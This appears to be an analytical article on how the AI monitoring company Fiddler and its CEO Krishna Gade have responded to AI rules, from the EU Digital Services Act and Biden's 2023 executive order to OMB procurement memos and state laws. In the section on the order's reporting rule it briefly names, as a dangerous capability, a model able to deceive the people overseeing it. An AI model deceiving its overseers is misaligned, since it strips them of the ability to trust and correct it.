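Fiddler and its chief executive, Krishna Gade, have welcomed AI regulation for years but have said little about what US rules should contain. Fiddler usually responds to a newly announced government rule by explaining how its software would help. In November 2023 it told businesses that President Biden's executive order on AI required them to share safety results, but that duty applied only to companies developing the most powerful models. Since 2025 Fiddler has written far more about controlling AI agents than about the law.

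### "AI regulations are here. Are you ready?"

In *AI regulations are here. Are you ready?* (2022), Gade argued for preparing early. The MLOps Community, a group for people who run machine-learning systems, published the article on 14 June 2022 with Fiddler as sponsor. It also appears on the group's site with the date 30 April 2024, but Gade treats the EU's Digital Services Act as a proposal, so the earlier date must be correct. Fiddler AI lists him as the author on its blog.

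The headline was premature, because most of what Gade named was still in preparation.

| What Gade named | What became of it |
|---|---|
| The EU's Digital Services Act | Became law in October 2022 and has applied in full since February 2024 |
| The White House's "AI Bill of Rights" | A non-binding blueprint, published in October 2022 |
| NIST's framework for managing AI risks | Voluntary guidance, published in January 2023 |
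| The US consumer finance regulator's position on credit models | A restatement of existing law |
| US agencies' requests for information about AI | Questions to industry, not rules |

Only the Digital Services Act became a new law, and Gade told companies to prepare for it first instead of tackling each law separately. That was poor advice for many of Fiddler's customers. The Act regulates online services such as social networks and marketplaces, so it doesn't cover a bank's credit model. Even platforms only have to disclose the main factors behind their recommendations, and the yearly independent audits Gade mentioned apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Gade left out the EU AI Act, which does cover credit scoring and which Fiddler had written about a year earlier.

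His argument was stronger for US lenders, who already had a good legal reason to want explanation software. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had just repeated that lenders must tell applicants why they were refused, even when the model is complex.

The AI Bill of Rights was non-binding, but it influenced rules that the White House budget office (OMB) issued for federal agencies under Biden, according to *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026). OMB kept minimum risk-management practices under Trump. These rules bind agencies but not the private companies Gade was addressing.

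### Who should answer for an AI system's decisions?

Gade traces his interest in the subject to Facebook, where he led a ranking team in 2016. According to Fiddler AI's *The Key Role of Explainable AI in the Next Decade*, he and his colleagues didn't really know why their models made their predictions. In a quotation on Qwoted's *Krishna Gade* page, he describes engineers shrugging and saying "it's just the model". George Kurtz gave almost the same description when he presented CrowdStrike's purchase of Fiddler in 2026.

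Gade thinks companies should build explanation into an AI system from the design stage onwards, and have people check the results and overrule the system where necessary. After Google launched explanation tools for its cloud customers, he also argued in Fiddler AI's *Explainable AI Goes Mainstream But Who Should Be Explaining?* that the company that builds a model shouldn't be the only one explaining it. He called for "a separation between church and state", with independent third parties doing the explaining.

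The worry is reasonable, since a model's builder has an obvious motive to make it look good. But Fiddler is independent only of the builder. If a bank builds its own credit model and buys Fiddler's software to explain it, Fiddler's customer is the company whose decisions are in question. The bank can also choose which applicants to use for comparison, which can change the main reason given for a refusal. Fiddler will find it harder to claim independence once it belongs to CrowdStrike, which sells its own AI agents.

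Gade says much less about what governments should do. In SiliconANGLE's *Fiddler Labs CEO Krishna Gade revamps AI models for trust and transparency* (2021), he said that AI regulations would become more common, "and I think they should be". He argued that some companies prefer to wait until AI becomes a problem for them, and regulation makes them act sooner. He had met regulators in Washington and worked on research with FinRegLab, a non-profit that studies technology in finance, but he didn't say which rules he wanted.

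There is no sign that Gade backs a particular bill. The notes for *Krishna Gade, CEO and Founder of Fiddler*, a September 2021 episode of the podcast AI and The Future of Work, list the Algorithmic Accountability Act as a reference, but that doesn't show that he supports it. The bill would suit Fiddler well. Its latest version would make companies with more than $50 million in revenue test their algorithms before and after launch and report to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Legisletter's *H.R. 5511*. Its sponsor introduced that version in September 2025, and it went to a House committee.

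By late 2024, Gade was telling companies not to wait for the law. At the end of Fiddler AI's webinar *GRC in Generative AI with Navrina Singh*, he urged them to put governance processes in place "whether you're regulated or unregulated".

In his two articles, Gade is more concerned with who explains a decision than with who remedies a bad one. Someone wrongly refused a loan needs the reasons, but also needs somebody with the power to reverse the decision or compensate them, and Gade doesn't say who that should be.

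### What the 2023 order required

Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023. The following week, Fiddler AI announced new features for language models in *Monitor and Analyze LLM Hallucinations, Safety, and PII with Fiddler LLM Observability* and called its platform "pivotal" in light of the order. Fiddler said the new standards included "mandating enterprises to share safety results of LLMs before launching into production".

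The reporting rule in section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is much narrower. Biden told the Commerce Secretary to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. A model might qualify if it could help amateurs make biological weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks or deceive the people overseeing it.

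The companies had to tell the federal government about:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training from attack
- who held the model's parameters, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer

Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report those clusters.

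To see how far a typical business was from the main threshold, take the usual estimate for training a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If a bank takes a finished model with 70 billion parameters and trains it further on a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of its own documents, the training takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/240,000 of the threshold. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1/16 of the threshold. No model released by then was known to have passed the threshold, so the bank would probably stay below it even if it also had to count the operations used to train the original model.

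The typical Fiddler customer almost certainly didn't have to report. Many weren't even training language models. In the November post, Fiddler describes a customer whose chatbot sends its questions to OpenAI. If either company had to report, it was OpenAI. The customers Fiddler named in July 2026 include Mastercard, Ally, AIG and Nielsen, none of which is known for building models on this scale.

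Fiddler was also wrong about the timing, since companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" and section 4.2 did not make them wait for approval before a launch. This mistake was common, and Scientific American's *Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start* also described the rule as requiring companies to share data before release. The summary at the end of Fiddler's post is more accurate about who had to report, referring to "AI developers" and "powerful AI systems".

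Fiddler could reasonably have told federal agencies that Biden's order meant they would need more monitoring, which would have been a better argument than the one it made. The order names monitoring after deployment as one way to ensure that AI works as intended. Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order* points out that Biden aimed the order mainly at federal agencies, including how they buy and use AI.

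### Rivals and critics

Other companies also linked the order to their own products. The chief executive of TruEra, a direct competitor, wrote that week that a sentence about safe, secure and trustworthy AI could have come from the company's mission statement. CalypsoAI (2023), which sells AI security software, applauded the order on the day Biden signed it. It urged the government to encourage better security among organisations that use language models, and then described its own product.

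TruEra went further than Fiddler by telling the government what to do next. Its chief executive argued that uncertainty often holds companies back more than regulation does. For instance, a lender that approves 60% of men and 50% of women may not know whether a regulator will accept the gap, so it uses less AI. TruEra wanted regulators to set acceptable levels, let companies decide how to meet them, and punish repeated violations instead of honest first mistakes. This gave lawmakers a proposal they could debate, though clear numerical limits would also have helped TruEra sell software for measuring them.

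The experts who spoke to Scientific American welcomed the order but thought it left too much out. The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa wanted stronger enforcement against biased algorithms. Cynthia Rudin, the critic of after-the-fact explanations, noted that it did nothing specific to protect biometric data such as face scans. Daniel Ho of Stanford doubted that agencies would finish the work, because he could verify fewer than half of the actions that earlier AI orders had required. The magazine also warned that a later president could easily reverse the order.

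The Trump administration made the opposite complaint, that Biden had burdened the industry. In the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), Trump took credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers. The reporting rule is weak evidence of such a burden because it affected so few companies. If Fiddler's description of the rule had been right, Trump's case would have been much stronger.

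### After the repeal

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025 and signed a replacement about removing barriers to American leadership in AI on 23 January. Glover's *What You Need to Know About the Biden-Harris Executive Order on AI* gives 23 January for both. Fiddler's page for government customers, *Strengthening National Security with Fiddler's Mission-Critical AI for Government Solutions*, still quotes In-Q-Tel, a Fiddler investor, praising the Navy project as "in line with the President's Executive Order".

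Fiddler's main statement on federal policy since then concerns a rule for agencies that buy language models. OMB issued the rule in December 2025, and Fiddler responded five days later with *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI*. Agencies must write the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality into their contracts. One way to test for neutrality is to compare a model's answers to two prompts that differ in a single detail, such as whether a tax plan is described as a Democratic or a Republican proposal. Fiddler says its software can generate and run such tests.

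Fiddler leaves out the politics of OMB's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo carries out a Trump order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", but Fiddler gives the order the memo's blander title. In 2023, Fiddler had presented its product as an answer to a Biden order that promised to advance equity and civil rights. Tools for measuring bias can serve both administrations, though the two mean different things by "bias".

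Fiddler also overstates the memo's reach by saying it applies to "all procured LLMs". Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* lists exceptions for some open-source models, contractors' incidental use and the Pentagon's national security systems. Fiddler cites its Navy work in the post, but the Navy's mine-detection models recognise images and aren't language models.

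The post's main argument is Gade's earlier one about independence. Fiddler says agencies shouldn't rely on sellers to assess their own models, and that the memo requires "independent monitoring infrastructure". According to Crowell & Moring, OMB mostly requires sellers to hand over information about how they built, trained and modified their models. An agency might sensibly buy independent monitoring to check that information, but that doesn't mean the memo requires it. The memo will expire after two years unless OMB extends it, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*.

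In the same post, Fiddler says it took part in a bipartisan House subcommittee roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence in the Real World" and discussed how its kind of software makes federal AI more trustworthy. It doesn't mention recommending a law.

Trump's order on advanced AI, signed on 2 June 2026, has even less to do with Fiddler's usual customers. It deals with models that the director of the National Security Agency identifies, using secret tests, as unusually good at cyberattacks. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump expressly ruled out using this part of the order to create a licensing system.

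One criticism of the order is that the NSA helps set the tests and also decides which models meet the threshold. This resembles Gade's argument about explanations. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* proposes that outside research centres assess the models, although the NSA would keep the final decision. No comment from Fiddler on the order has turned up.

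### State laws

In the webinar with Navrina Singh, who runs the governance company Credo AI, Gade said Fiddler's insurance customers had asked how to comply with Colorado's rules for their industry. He asked Singh whether different state laws would leave the country with fragmented rules. Singh said they would, and predicted that Congress wouldn't pass a single federal law for at least a couple of years. Gade didn't say whether he would prefer one.

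Colorado has since shown the risk of buying software for one state law. In May 2026 it replaced its general AI law with a narrower one, weeks before the original was due to take effect. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the FTC has suggested that federal law may override even the new version. Trump had already issued an order in December 2025 seeking to limit state regulation of AI. No Fiddler statement on either development has turned up.

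### From compliance to security

Fiddler's blog shows a shift in emphasis toward AI agents. Of the 24 posts it lists from January 2025 to February 2026, ten have "agent" or "agentic" in the title and only one names a government rule. In early 2026 the blog had categories for responsible AI, explainable AI, and bias and fairness. By mid-2026 those were gone, and there was a category for *Agentic AI Blogs*. Gade's biography for the AI Infra Summit in September 2026 describes his work on controlling models and agents and doesn't mention regulation.

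The spread of agents is a likelier cause of this change than the repeal of Biden's order, because a company that lets software act on its behalf has to worry about what the software might do. When Fiddler raised $30 million in January 2026, Gade compared agents to the move to cloud computing and said that companies "need a control plane" for them. The repeal probably wasn't the cause, because Fiddler introduced its guardrails only two days later, on 22 January 2025, and must have been working on them for some time. It was already offering tests for hostile prompts in November 2023.

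Fiddler still markets its product partly on compliance. Its July 2026 product description lists NIST's risk framework, US health privacy law, the EU AI Act and guidance for banks and insurers. It also says that the advertising company Integral Ad Science, a customer, used the software to produce audit evidence for regulators. TechIntelPro's *Fiddler AI Raises $30M Series C for AI Agent Control Plane* includes regulatory fines among the costs of an agent's failure.

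But the rules Fiddler now offers to enforce in real time are mainly ones its customers set. A bank's AI agent could follow them all and still refuse a loan without giving the reasons that US law requires.
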